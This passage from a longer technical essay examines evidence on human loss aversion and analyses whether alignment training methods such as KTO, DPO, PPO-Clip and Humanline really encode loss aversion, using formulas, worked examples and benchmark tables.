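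The journal that published Gal and Rucker's 2018 article also printed two replies. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, agree that loss aversion is less universal than many researchers assume, but call the article's conclusion overstated. They reject the comparisons between keeping and acquiring things as evidence against loss aversion, and point out that people refuse bets with very favourable average payoffs. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*, also think the evidence for loss aversion is weaker than commonly believed. They suggest that people may use several reference points at once, and that the status quo is not always neutral. For example, someone unhappy with their job may see staying in it as a loss.

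Experiments on pay avoid the problem of inertia, because people have to work to get the money however the experimenter describes it. Ericson and Fuster describe one in which Hossain and List gave some factory workers a provisional bonus that they would lose if they missed a target, and offered others the same bonus for reaching the target. Productivity was higher when workers stood to lose the bonus, most reliably when it depended on a group's performance. In another study, teachers who had to return money if their students missed targets raised maths scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, whereas ordinary bonuses had no detectable effect. But paying students directly worked equally well whether the payment was described as a gain or a loss.

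### Price gaps without loss-averse gambling

If loss aversion causes both the endowment effect and the refusal of coin tosses, the two should occur together. Zeif and Yechiam tested this with 400 online participants. Each person priced a lottery ticket once as a buyer and once as a seller, and considered hypothetical coin tosses for about $6. On average, participants asked for 4.28 experimental dollars as sellers and offered 2.47 as buyers, a ratio of 1.73. Yet 52% accepted the even coin toss, and the mean λ was 0.91.

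These are group averages, so they don't show that each person with a price gap lacked loss aversion. People who avoided more of the coin tosses had slightly larger price gaps, but the correlation was only 0.17. Mrkva and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.55 using a model car. In their study, both tasks used lists in rising order, so people who treated each list as a search for the best deal would have scored highly on both measures.

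However, the ticket is a weak test of how people value possessions. It had a 1% chance of paying 20 experimental dollars, and 100 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar. The average payoff was a fifth of a cent, and even buyers offered more than 12 times that. The gap between the prices was less than two cents. People may not have thought carefully about such small sums, in which case the misunderstandings that concerned Plott and Zeiler could easily have produced the gap.

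A larger study by Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, supports the same conclusion. In a representative sample of 3,000 US adults, people who asked a high price to sell a lottery ticket were no more likely to offer a high price to buy one, and the gap between a person's two prices was unrelated to their λ. We cannot infer from an average price gap how the same people will treat losses in another setting.

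### How much losses hurt

A person can refuse a bet because they expect losing to hurt more than winning would please them, but they may be wrong. In two experiments reported in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2006), people predicted that losses would affect them more than equal gains. When they gambled, losses affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it.

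This affects which λ applies to ratings. Someone considering a coin toss has to predict how they will feel about the outcome, so an exaggerated fear of losing can affect the choice, but a person rating a reply has already read it and doesn't have to predict their reaction. If the asymmetry is mostly in the prediction, a λ estimated from gambles will be too high for ratings.

But reported feelings depend on the scale used to measure them. In *Comparing Gains and Losses*, McGraw, Larsen, Kahneman and Schkade (2010) found that losses had a greater effect than gains when the task encouraged people to compare the two. The difference disappeared when the task discouraged this comparison, especially when it used a single scale from negative through neutral to positive.

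Their explanation is that people tend to judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains. Someone might call losing $50 "moderately bad" because they can imagine much larger losses, and winning $50 "moderately good" because they can imagine much larger gains. The two answers are equally far from the middle of the scale, even if the loss affects them more. However, people asked to compare a loss with a gain directly may repeat the common belief that losses hurt more instead of reporting what they feel.

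The amount of money also matters. Harinck and co-authors found in 2007 that people rated small gains as more intense than equally small losses, but the reverse for large sums. Gal writes in the Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* that people do not rate losing $10 as more intense than gaining $10. Collins disagrees, and thinks there is better evidence that losses have a greater psychological impact than that this impact makes people avoid them.

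Loss-averse choices might not come from stronger feelings about losses. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues note the lack of clear evidence for such a link. Query theory explains these choices through attention and memory. An owner who considers selling a mug may think first of reasons to keep it, which can make it harder to think of reasons to sell. The owner would then ask a high price without expecting much pain from losing the mug.

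### Learning from good and bad surprises

People also have to learn how good things are from experience. A common model gives each option an estimated value, Q, and updates it after every outcome. If the outcome is r, the prediction error is δ = r − Q, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The two-learning-rate model allows people to respond differently to these two kinds of surprise:

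new Q = Q + α⁺δ if δ is positive, and new Q = Q + α⁻δ if δ is negative.

Each learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1. Suppose a person expects 4 from an option and has an α⁺ of 0.3 and an α⁻ of 0.1. If the option pays 10, the error is 6 and the estimate rises by 1.8 to 5.8. If the person loses 10 instead, the error is −14 and the estimate falls by 1.4 to 2.6. The negative error is more than twice as large as the positive one but changes the estimate less.

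For an option that is equally likely to win G or lose L, the estimate eventually settles around

(α⁺G − α⁻L) / (α⁺ + α⁻).

This is positive if α⁻/α⁺ is below G/L, the same rule as for λ in a coin toss. The person in the example has a ratio of one third, so an option that wins or loses 10 seems to them worth about 5. They would look loss tolerant to an experimenter who saw only their choices.

The ratio α⁻/α⁺ differs from λ, though, because it applies to results that are worse than expected, even if the person hasn't lost anything. For example, an option that pays 20 or nothing with equal chances has an average payoff of 10, but this learner's estimate settles around 15. If people count gains and losses from zero, the option has no loss for λ to multiply, but the learning rates still change the estimate.

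In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (2017), Lefebvre, Palminteri and colleagues fitted this model to the choices of 85 people in two experiments. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols and learned by trial and error which symbols paid more often. In one experiment the bad outcome was winning nothing, and in the other it was losing money. On average, α⁺ was higher than α⁻, meaning that people learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from those that were worse.

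In a related experiment the same year, Palminteri and colleagues also showed people what they would have received from the option they had not chosen. People learned more about that option from outcomes that were worse than expected. They seemed to favour information that confirmed they had chosen well, whether good news about their own option or bad news about the other. A person who rates a reply without having chosen it might not show the same bias.

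Other studies disagree about the direction. Gershman (2015), in *Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?*, ran a series of experiments and mostly found that α⁻ was higher than α⁺, whether rewards were common or rare. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* describes a similar conflict in research on risk. Several studies found that people who learn from feedback take more risks with gains and fewer with losses, the reverse of what they usually do when told the odds. Others found that people avoided risk with gains.

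Habit also complicates these results, because people who tend to repeat their previous choice will stick with an option after a bad outcome. Fitting a model without a term for habit can then underestimate α⁻, as Katahira showed in 2018. Part of the apparent preference for good news could come from habit, and studies that handle it differently may reach different estimates from the same behaviour.

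### Loss aversion in gambles learned from experience

In most studies of λ, researchers tell people the possible payoffs and their probabilities. In a sampling experiment, people instead draw outcomes from each option as often as they like, without gaining or losing anything, and then make one choice that counts. They may draw a gain of 12 on some tries and a loss of 10 on others, and must estimate from these draws how likely each result is.

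The psychologists Nuno Busch and Thorsten Pachur combined the experiments that used both methods with mixed gambles. Their 2024 poster, *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, lists six data sets, with 439 people in the description conditions and 485 in the experience conditions, including some who took part in both. Each data set had between 10 and 34 mixed gambles, and people drew an average of 13 to 52 samples before choosing. Most of the data sets showed loss aversion with both methods. The difference between the methods was only 0.14 standard deviations, and the analysis could not rule out a difference of zero.

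By 2025, Busch and Pachur reported in the conference abstract *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?* that loss aversion seemed higher when people learned from experience. Their total of more than 430 people per condition is consistent with the earlier data, so the stronger result may have come from a change in the analysis rather than from new participants.

Their later abstract, *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?*, reports that the difference is substantial and that a large new study confirmed it. The new study is better evidence than another analysis of the original six data sets, because those contained few mixed gambles and some small samples. The abstract gives no value of λ for either method, so it cannot replace the usual estimates from described gambles.

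The finding conflicts with earlier research. Seidler, in *Loss Aversion in Choices Versus Valuations from Experience*, cites studies in which loss aversion was weaker when people learned from experience. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. In many of the earlier studies, people chose repeatedly and received a payoff each time, so a single loss mattered little and they could learn from it. In the sampling experiments, people learned first and then made one decision that counted.

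Busch and Pachur suggest that asymmetric learning during sampling could be responsible. For this to make people look more loss averse, they would have to learn more from bad draws than from good ones, the opposite of what Lefebvre and colleagues found. That is possible, because people who are only sampling have not yet chosen an option, so they have no choice to defend. It is hard to distinguish this explanation from a heavier weight on losses at the final decision using choices alone, since the two ratios have the same effect on an even-odds gamble.

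### Ratings of good and bad performance

Customer surveys are closer to ratings of AI replies, because people report how satisfied they are with something they have used. Anderson and Sullivan (1993), in *The Antecedents and Consequences of Customer Satisfaction for Firms*, analysed a survey of 22,300 customers in Sweden and found that quality below expectations affected satisfaction more than quality above them.

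Mittal, Ross and Baldasare (1998), in *The Asymmetric Impact of Negative and Positive Attribute-Level Performance on Overall Satisfaction and Repurchase Intentions*, used one survey of 4,517 health-care customers and two surveys of car owners, with 9,359 and 13,759 people. Poor performance on an individual feature of a product or service lowered overall satisfaction more than good performance on the same feature raised it. Satisfaction also showed diminishing sensitivity to both good and poor performance.

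The samples are much larger than those in most experiments on λ, but the surveys do not isolate loss aversion. Many customers are already fairly satisfied. If the average rating is 6 on a seven-point scale, excellent performance can raise it by only one point, while terrible performance can lower it by five. Each customer also rates both the features and the overall experience, so someone annoyed by one serious problem may mark everything down.

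Some of the asymmetry may also come from differences in the consequences. Brakes that fail can injure the driver, while brakes that work slightly better than expected make little difference. Similarly, a wrong answer about medicine can harm someone, while pleasant wording adds little to a correct one.

None of these studies measured loss aversion in people rating a language model's replies, and counting thumbs up and thumbs down would not be enough to measure it. A $10 loss is the same size as a $10 gain, but good and bad replies have no common unit. Before calculating λ, researchers would need a bad reply that is as far below the rater's reference point as a good one is above it. They could compare replies by the time each saves or wastes, then ask how much saved time would make up for a given amount of wasted time. Asking instead what users would pay for a good reply and what they would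 accept to put up with a bad one would raise the same problems as the mug experiments.

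## How Kahneman-Tversky Optimization builds a value function into training

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had no measurement of how much worse a bad reply feels than a good one, so in *KTO* they adapted Tversky and Kahneman's value function for money. They changed the outcome, the reference point, the shape of the curve and the loss-aversion coefficient λ. Whether the result still contains loss aversion depends on these changes.

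### The implied reward and the reference point

A gamble pays an amount of money, but a reply to a prompt has no price. KTO uses an implied reward instead, which measures how much training has changed the reply's probability:

r = log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model).

The value of r is positive if training has made a reply more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. If a reply has 200 fragments and training makes each of them 5% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as probable, and r is about 9.8.

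The word "reward" comes from the mathematics behind DPO. Suppose a developer wants a model that maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, with the size of the penalty set by β. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving this formula for the reward gives the reward for which a given trained model would be the best one. That reward is β times r, where r is the log of the trained model's probability for the reply divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO compares two replies to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. KTO uses one reply at a time, so the term does not cancel, and Ethayarajh and colleagues have to assume that it averages out to zero across prompts.

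The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the replies the model would give to all prompts. This reflects the assumption that people judge a reply against everything they have seen, not just against one alternative. The average is also a standard measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. Generating new replies at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate the average by pairing each prompt in a batch with a reply to a different prompt and averaging r over these mismatched pairs. If the result is negative, they use zero, because the true average can't be negative.

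Subtracting z₀ discourages the model from raising the probability of a good reply by making all text of that general kind more probable. If the model did this, z₀ would rise along with r, and the training loss would hardly change. To lower the loss much, the model has to learn what was good about that particular reply.

### The logistic curve, the training loss and its gradient

Tversky and Kahneman's curve raises each amount to a power, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found hard to optimise. They replaced it with the logistic curve, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which climbs from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 at zero, where it is steepest, and flattens in both directions, so it keeps diminishing sensitivity for both gains and losses. They also replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable replies and λ_U for undesirable ones. If u = β(r − z₀), the value of a reply is

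v = λ_D σ(u) if it is desirable, and v = λ_U σ(−u) if it is undesirable.

A desirable reply therefore has a higher value when the model makes it more probable, and an undesirable reply has a higher value when the model makes it less probable. The training loss is the average distance from the highest possible value:

training loss = average of λ_D(1 − σ(u)) for desirable replies and λ_U σ(u) for undesirable ones.

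The penalty weight w from the first section is λ_U/λ_D, and both λ_U and λ_D are 1 by default. β is usually about 0.1, so the reply in the example above would have a u of about 1 if z₀ were zero.

The gradient shows how strongly each example pushes on the model's parameters. For a single reply it is

±λ β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) × (gradient of the log probability of the reply),

where λ is the weight for the reply's label. The sign is negative for a desirable reply, so the update makes it more probable, and positive for an undesirable one. The algorithm treats z₀ as a constant in this calculation, which makes training more stable.

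The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is 0.25 when u is 0, about 0.20 when u is 1 or −1, and less than 0.01 when u is 5 or −5. KTO therefore learns most from replies near the reference point and almost nothing from those far away, including replies labelled bad that the model strongly favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this can help because such examples may be mislabelled, but they acknowledge that the model could also fail to learn from difficult but important examples.

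The logistic curve flattens much more for large losses than the 1992 value function does. A loss ten times as large counts about 7.6 times as much on the 1992 curve, while moving from a u of −1 to a u of −10 on the logistic curve only slightly more than doubles the distance below the reference value of 0.5.

### Human-aware losses and the curve inside DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that some older training methods already contained a value function their inventors hadn't planned. They call a training loss human-aware if it amounts to maximising the value of a reward measured from a reference point. The reference point must be an average reward over some set of prompts and replies. The value function must never fall as the reward rises, and it must be concave for gains, meaning it never gets steeper as the gain grows.

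The definition does not require loss aversion. It also does not require diminishing sensitivity to losses, because a minority of people in the 1979 experiments avoided risk when facing losses as well as gains. The class includes DPO and PPO-Clip, a widely used reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can gain from changing the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless write that the curves in these methods incorporate "a sense of loss aversion".

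In DPO, the reward is β times r for the reply the rater preferred, and the reference point is the same quantity for the reply the rater rejected. If u is the difference, the value function is log σ(u). This table compares moving up from zero with moving down by the same distance:

| Distance from zero | Rise in value | Drop in value | Drop ÷ rise | Slope below ÷ slope above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
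| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 1.63 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 1.434 | 2.53 | 7.39 |

DPO's curve always drops more for a loss than it rises for an equal gain, so it meets Kahneman and Tversky's original definition of loss aversion. But it has no kink at zero, because its slope there is 0.5 on both sides. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2025) lists both a kink and a dislike of every even bet as forms of loss aversion, and DPO's curve has only the second.

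DPO's curve also meets the strictest definition of loss aversion that Abdellaoui and colleagues tested, which requires the curve to be steeper at every loss than at every gain. So does any curve that bends downwards throughout, including the logarithm of total wealth, the older explanation of caution. Ethayarajh and colleagues distinguish risk aversion, which concerns the value function's curvature, from loss aversion, which concerns its steepness. By that distinction, DPO's curve is risk averse, and its asymmetry isn't separate evidence of loss aversion.

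The size of the asymmetry also depends on β, which engineers set to control how far the model can move from the reference model. Suppose the preferred reply's r is 10 higher than the rejected reply's. The ratio of drop to rise at that distance is 1.63 if β is 0.1, but 1.05 if β is 0.01. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every u is zero and the two slopes are equal.

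PPO-Clip has a similar shape, with straight lines instead of a smooth curve. Let q be the probability the model now gives to a fragment of text, divided by the probability it gave before the update. If the fragment turned out better than average, raising q increases the value, but only until q reaches a limit, such as 1.2. Lowering q reduces the value with no matching limit. Raising q from 1 to 1.4 therefore adds only 0.2 to the value, while lowering it from 1 to 0.6 subtracts 0.4, a ratio of 2. For changes of up to 0.2, the ratio is 1. The asymmetry comes from the limit, which was introduced to keep training stable.

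### Whether the human-like shape helps

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared human-aware training losses with others on seven language models with 1.4 billion to 30 billion parameters. At every size, DPO and a simplified version of PPO, both of which use human-aware losses, did at least as well as two methods that don't, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The methods differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the definition of a human-aware loss matters. It also can't show that loss aversion helps, since the definition doesn't require it.

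Changing the curve while keeping the rest of KTO the same is a better test. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the symmetric logistic curve with DPO's log σ(u), on which losses count for more than equal gains. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 39.9 to 36.4, and the score on a set of maths word problems fell from 53.5 to 42.5. A straight line did worse still, with an average of 29.7. So curvature seems to help, but the asymmetric curve did worse than the symmetric one. One possible reason is that log σ(u) doesn't flatten for losses, so mislabelled examples keep affecting training at nearly full strength.

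Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO for image generators and got a similar result. They compared the logistic curve with log σ(u), which they called "loss-averse", and with its mirror image, which favours risk. In a small test, they trained models to produce points on a plane, with one cluster marked desirable and another undesirable. With log σ(u), the model avoided the undesirable cluster so strongly that it moved away from the desirable one too. With the mirror image, it kept producing some undesirable points, and the logistic curve gave the best balance between avoiding the undesirable cluster and staying near the desirable one.

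In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used the logistic curve, and human judges preferred the resulting images to those from an image version of DPO 69% of the time. The researchers also sampled desirable images far more often than their share of the data set, which works in the opposite direction from loss aversion. They regard the best choice of curve as an open question and note that, apart from the reference point, it is unclear which assumptions about human behaviour apply.

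### Why KTO's weights are not λ

With equal weights, KTO's curve is symmetric around u = 0. Raising u from 0 to 1 raises the value of a desirable reply by 0.23, and lowering u from 0 to −1 reduces it by the same amount. At any equal distance above and below 0, the changes in value are the same size and the slopes are equal.

When both of its weights are 1, KTO gives a good and a bad reply equal weight in the gradient if they are the same distance from the reference point. Descriptions of KTO often suggest that losses count for more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs up because people feel losses more strongly, but it lists both default weights as 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes KTO's loss aversion to "asymmetric saturation", but the logistic curve flattens at the same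 rate on both sides.

The one real source of asymmetry is that z₀ can rise above zero but not fall below it. Suppose z₀ has reached 5 and β is 0.1. If training has raised r to 10 for a good reply and lowered it to −10 for a bad one, u is 0.5 for the good reply and −1.5 for the bad one. The bad reply is further from the reference point, so its influence on training is about 63% as strong as the good reply's. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention this faster saturation. In this example it weakens the influence of undesirable replies, whereas loss aversion would suggest strengthening it.

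An engineer can make the weights unequal, and *ToolRec* (2026), a paper on suggesting queries to users of digital assistants, describes KTO's two weights as a model of human loss aversion. But λ in prospect theory applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO's weights depend on the label. Suppose λ_D is 1 and λ_U is 2.25:

| Label | Value at the reference point | Change if u rises to 1 | Change if u falls to −1 |
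|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 0.50 | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Undesirable | 1.13 | −0.52 | +0.52 |

The weights make both the increase and the decrease larger for the undesirable reply, but the two are still equal for each label, so a desirable reply that has fallen below the reference point gets no extra weight. If the weights worked like λ, the decrease would be larger than the increase for both labels.

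Ethayarajh and colleagues explicitly make this substitution. They apply the weights to desirable and undesirable outputs, and treat those labels as the equivalents of a gain and a loss. This is a reasonable alternative if the outcome is the reply itself. A user gains something from a good reply and loses something from a bad one, and r only measures how training has changed the probability of each reply. But then the rater's label, rather than z₀, determines what counts as a gain or a loss.

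KTO performs well without weighting losses more heavily than gains. With its default equal weights, it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In a human evaluation with 214 comparisons for each method, people preferred the KTO model's reply to a reference answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO.

### What unequal weights do when raters disagree

If several people rate the same reply, some may mark it desirable and others undesirable. Let p be the share who approve. The reply's contribution to the training loss is

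p λ_D(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p) λ_U σ(u) = p λ_D + [(1 − p) λ_U − p λ_D] σ(u).

Making the reply more probable raises σ(u), which lowers the training loss only if the part in square brackets is negative. KTO therefore pushes the reply up only if

p > λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D).

The threshold doesn't depend on how probable the reply already is, because both labels apply to the same reply and the curve's slope is the same for both.

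Ethayarajh and colleagues use this kind of expression to study cases where raters disagree about which of two replies is better. They show that with equal weights, where the threshold is 50%, the best KTO model always gives the reply that the majority prefers, but the best DPO model might not. For example, when 60% of raters prefer the first reply and β is 0.1, DPO still favours the second if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as probable as the first.

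By their expression, if λ_U is 2.25 times λ_D, KTO raises a reply's probability only when more than 69% of raters approve of it. The threshold is 57% for a ratio of 1.31, the lower of the two main meta-analytic averages, and 66% for the higher average, 1.955. Suppose 60% of raters approve of one reply and 40% approve of another. With equal weights, KTO makes the first more likely and the second less likely. With a ratio of 2.25, it makes both less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other replies, including some that nobody has rated.

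This threshold is the closest KTO comes to loss aversion. Someone whose loss aversion coefficient is λ follows the same rule, accepting a bet to win or lose the same amount only if the chance of winning is above λ/(1 + λ). If every user felt a bad reply 2.25 times as strongly as a good one, the 69% threshold would maximise their total satisfaction.

But unequal harms could justify the same threshold, as with the medical scans, and so could fairness. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that always following the majority conflicts with theories of justice that prioritize the worst off. A larger λ_U would stop the model from learning replies that a large minority dislikes.

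In many data sets each reply has only one rating, so p is either 0 or 1, and training makes the reply more or less likely according to its label, whatever the weights. The weights can still matter because the model uses shared parameters to produce similar replies. If people like most replies of a certain kind but dislike some, a higher λ_U can make the model avoid that kind of reply altogether.

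### Money and text

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" describes the value function for money as "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and raises the question of which function would fit better. It does not present the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 as a description of how people judge replies.

A better estimate of λ would solve only part of the problem. In a money experiment, the horizontal axis of the value function shows the amount a person wins or loses. In KTO, it shows how much training has changed a reply's probability (r), which the reader never sees. A dull reply can have a high r because the reference model rarely produced it, and an excellent one can have an r of zero because the reference model already produced it often.

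### Humanline: from losses to distorted probabilities

Prospect theory also covers how people distort probabilities. The KTO paper left this out because users do not see the probabilities of a model's possible replies, but *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) centres a new argument on it.

The researchers wanted to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online training, the model keeps generating new replies, and a scoring system rates them. In offline training, it learns from a fixed set of replies, which may come from other models. Online training takes more time and computing power. The usual explanations for its better results are technical, such as that newly generated replies cover more of what the model might produce.

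Liu and colleagues suggest that online training also comes closer to how people perceive a model. In prospect theory, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. For example, if a gamble has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100, a person might treat these chances as 50% and 30%. If people distort the probabilities of a model's replies in the same way, a developer who wants to maximise the value people perceive should train on replies in proportion to the distorted probabilities. Replies the model has just generated follow its true probabilities, so they are likely to match the distorted ones more closely than old replies from a different model would.

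The second part of the argument concerns clipping, PPO's limit on changes in a fragment's probability. GRPO, a related method that scores each reply against others to the same prompt, uses the same limit. Liu and colleagues describe a training procedure that imitates distorted perception by ignoring fragments whose ratio of new to old probability falls below a random cut-off. They prove that clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a more general version of this procedure.

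The proof puts clipping and human-like distortion in the same mathematical family, but far apart within it, so it doesn't show that clipping matches human perception. To imitate people, the random cut-off has to follow a distribution whose shape depends on γ, which measures the distortion and is below 1 for most people. The proof gets PPO's fixed cut-off by letting the corresponding number grow without limit.

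The practical method, also called humanline, changes an existing training method in two ways. It regularly replaces the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier, and it clips the ratio of each token's probabilities under the trained and reference models before calculating the loss. The best range for following instructions was 0.22 to 4.48. These limits are −1.5 and 1.5 on the logarithmic scale that KTO uses for rewards, so they are equally far from zero, although Liu and colleagues call this kind of clipping asymmetric because the range can be uneven.

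They tested the method on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A second language model judged how often its replies were better than those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length:

| Training method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

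With humanline, offline training did about as well as online training for all three methods, and for GRPO it was more than six times as fast. On a set of maths problems, a smaller model reached about 59% accuracy both with standard online GRPO and with a humanline version that generated new answers 64 times less often.

Data quality still mattered. With a 27-billion-parameter model, offline DPO with humanline matched online training when the replies came from one source but fell about ten percentage points short when they came from another.

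These results show that the two changes are useful, but they are weak evidence about human perception. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, not from clipping. The timing of the update also mattered. Performance was much worse when the reference model was replaced after each round of learning, which made it identical to the model being trained. Prospect theory gives no obvious reason why this timing should matter to a user. The maths result is also hard to explain through perception, because an answer is right or wrong however people perceive its probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception might still play a role because the model reasons in human language.

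The KTO runs set λ_D to 1.1 and λ_U to 1, which gave desirable replies slightly more weight. With those weights, a reply needs approval from only about 48% of raters for training to favor it. The improvement from humanline therefore did not come from weighting undesirable replies more heavily.

The whole argument depends on the assumption that people distort the probabilities of a model's replies in the same way as the probabilities of winning money. Liu and colleagues did not test this assumption and list it as a limitation. In the original experiments, people answered questions about gambles with a few possible outcomes, whereas a model can produce an enormous number of replies. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to measure how people perceive probabilities over so many replies.

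Developers can adopt a similar technique without accepting this explanation. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports Ethayarajh saying that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a mixture of online and humanline training. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a rule that ignores any fragment whose probability has changed too much in either direction since the model generated it, and presents the rule as a way to prevent unstable training.

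## What happened when the weights were varied

KTO's weights for desirable and undesirable replies, λ_D and λ_U, are both 1 by default. After trying other values, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The ratio compares the total weight of the good examples with that of the bad ones. If there are equally many of each, a good example should count for between one and one and a half times as much as a bad one. A λ of 2.25 would put the ratio at 0.44, so the advice is the reverse of loss aversion.

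Ethayarajh and colleagues think that favouring good replies works better because most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding harm matters most, such as in preventing toxic text, but did not test this. They justify both choices of weights by what the task requires, not by how strongly people feel about bad replies.

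### One good example for every ten bad ones

Suppose users gave 100 replies a thumbs up and 1,000 a thumbs down. With equal weights, the bad replies have ten times the total weight of the good ones. If λ_U stays at 1, raising λ_D to 10 makes the totals equal, and raising it to 15 reaches the top of the recommended range. The penalty weight w (λ_U/λ_D) is then between about 0.07 and 0.1.

If the counts were reversed, the same advice would put w between 6.7 and 10, even if users felt the same about each reply.

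Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this correction on Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They started with equal numbers of good and bad replies, discarded 90% of the good ones at random, and set λ_D to 13.33, which makes the ratio 4:3. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data set.

The weight works here because it compensates for the discarded approvals. With equal weights and all the data, KTO favours a reply if more than half its raters approve. Discarding 90% of the approvals lowers a 50% approval rate to 9%, and a λ_D of 10 lowers KTO's threshold to 9% as well. But if nothing had been discarded and users really disliked ten of every eleven replies, the same weight would make the model favour a reply that only 10% of its raters liked.

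The best ratio also depended on the data. In experiments with imbalanced samples from three collections of human preferences, 4:3 worked best whichever kind of example was rarer. With UltraFeedback, a data set rated by a language model, 1:1 worked best.

### Five settings on one model

The most detailed test used Zephyr-β-SFT, another model with 7 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback for one pass through the data, with equal numbers of good and bad replies. They fixed λ_U at 1 and varied λ_D. The benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (maths word problems), HumanEval (short programming problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects):

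| λ_D | Penalty weight w | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 57.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 58.1 |

Two of these penalty weights happen to be close to the meta-analytic averages for λ in people. Compared with equal weights, a w of 1.33, close to the lower average of 1.31, lowered the model's score by only 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 1.5 on GSM8K. A w of 2, close to the higher average of 1.955, lowered the scores by 22 and 6.5 points, and gave the model its worst result on BIG-Bench Hard.

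Favouring good replies did not help much either. A λ_D of 1.33 is inside the recommended range, but it scored 7 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard than equal weights, and 5 points lower than a λ_D of 0.75, which is outside the range. It was ahead on HumanEval, but the highest and lowest scores there differ by about four problems out of 164. On this data set the sweep supports equal weights, which agrees with the 1:1 ratio that worked best in the imbalanced experiments.

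The results have no error bars, and some of the differences could easily be noise. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if the test used 200 questions. In that case the gap between 53.5 and 52.0 is three questions, and even the gap between 53.5 and 43.0 is only about twice its standard error. The 22-point fall on BIG-Bench Hard is less likely to be noise.

The best weights might also change with other settings. To compare methods fairly, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's usual learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They now recommend a rate ten times as high for KTO and found that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting. When they tuned KTO for two newer models, they varied the learning rate and β but left both weights at 1.

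A more basic limitation is that these benchmarks count only correct answers, so an insulting or dangerous reply to a maths problem scores zero, the same as a polite mistake. The sweep therefore can't show which weights would be best for users who mind some bad replies much more than others.

### Which parts of KTO produce the improvement

Besides replacing KTO's curve, Ethayarajh and colleagues tried fixing its reference point, and they kept the weights equal each time. The starting model in this table is the one that they then trained with each method:

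| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with the reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

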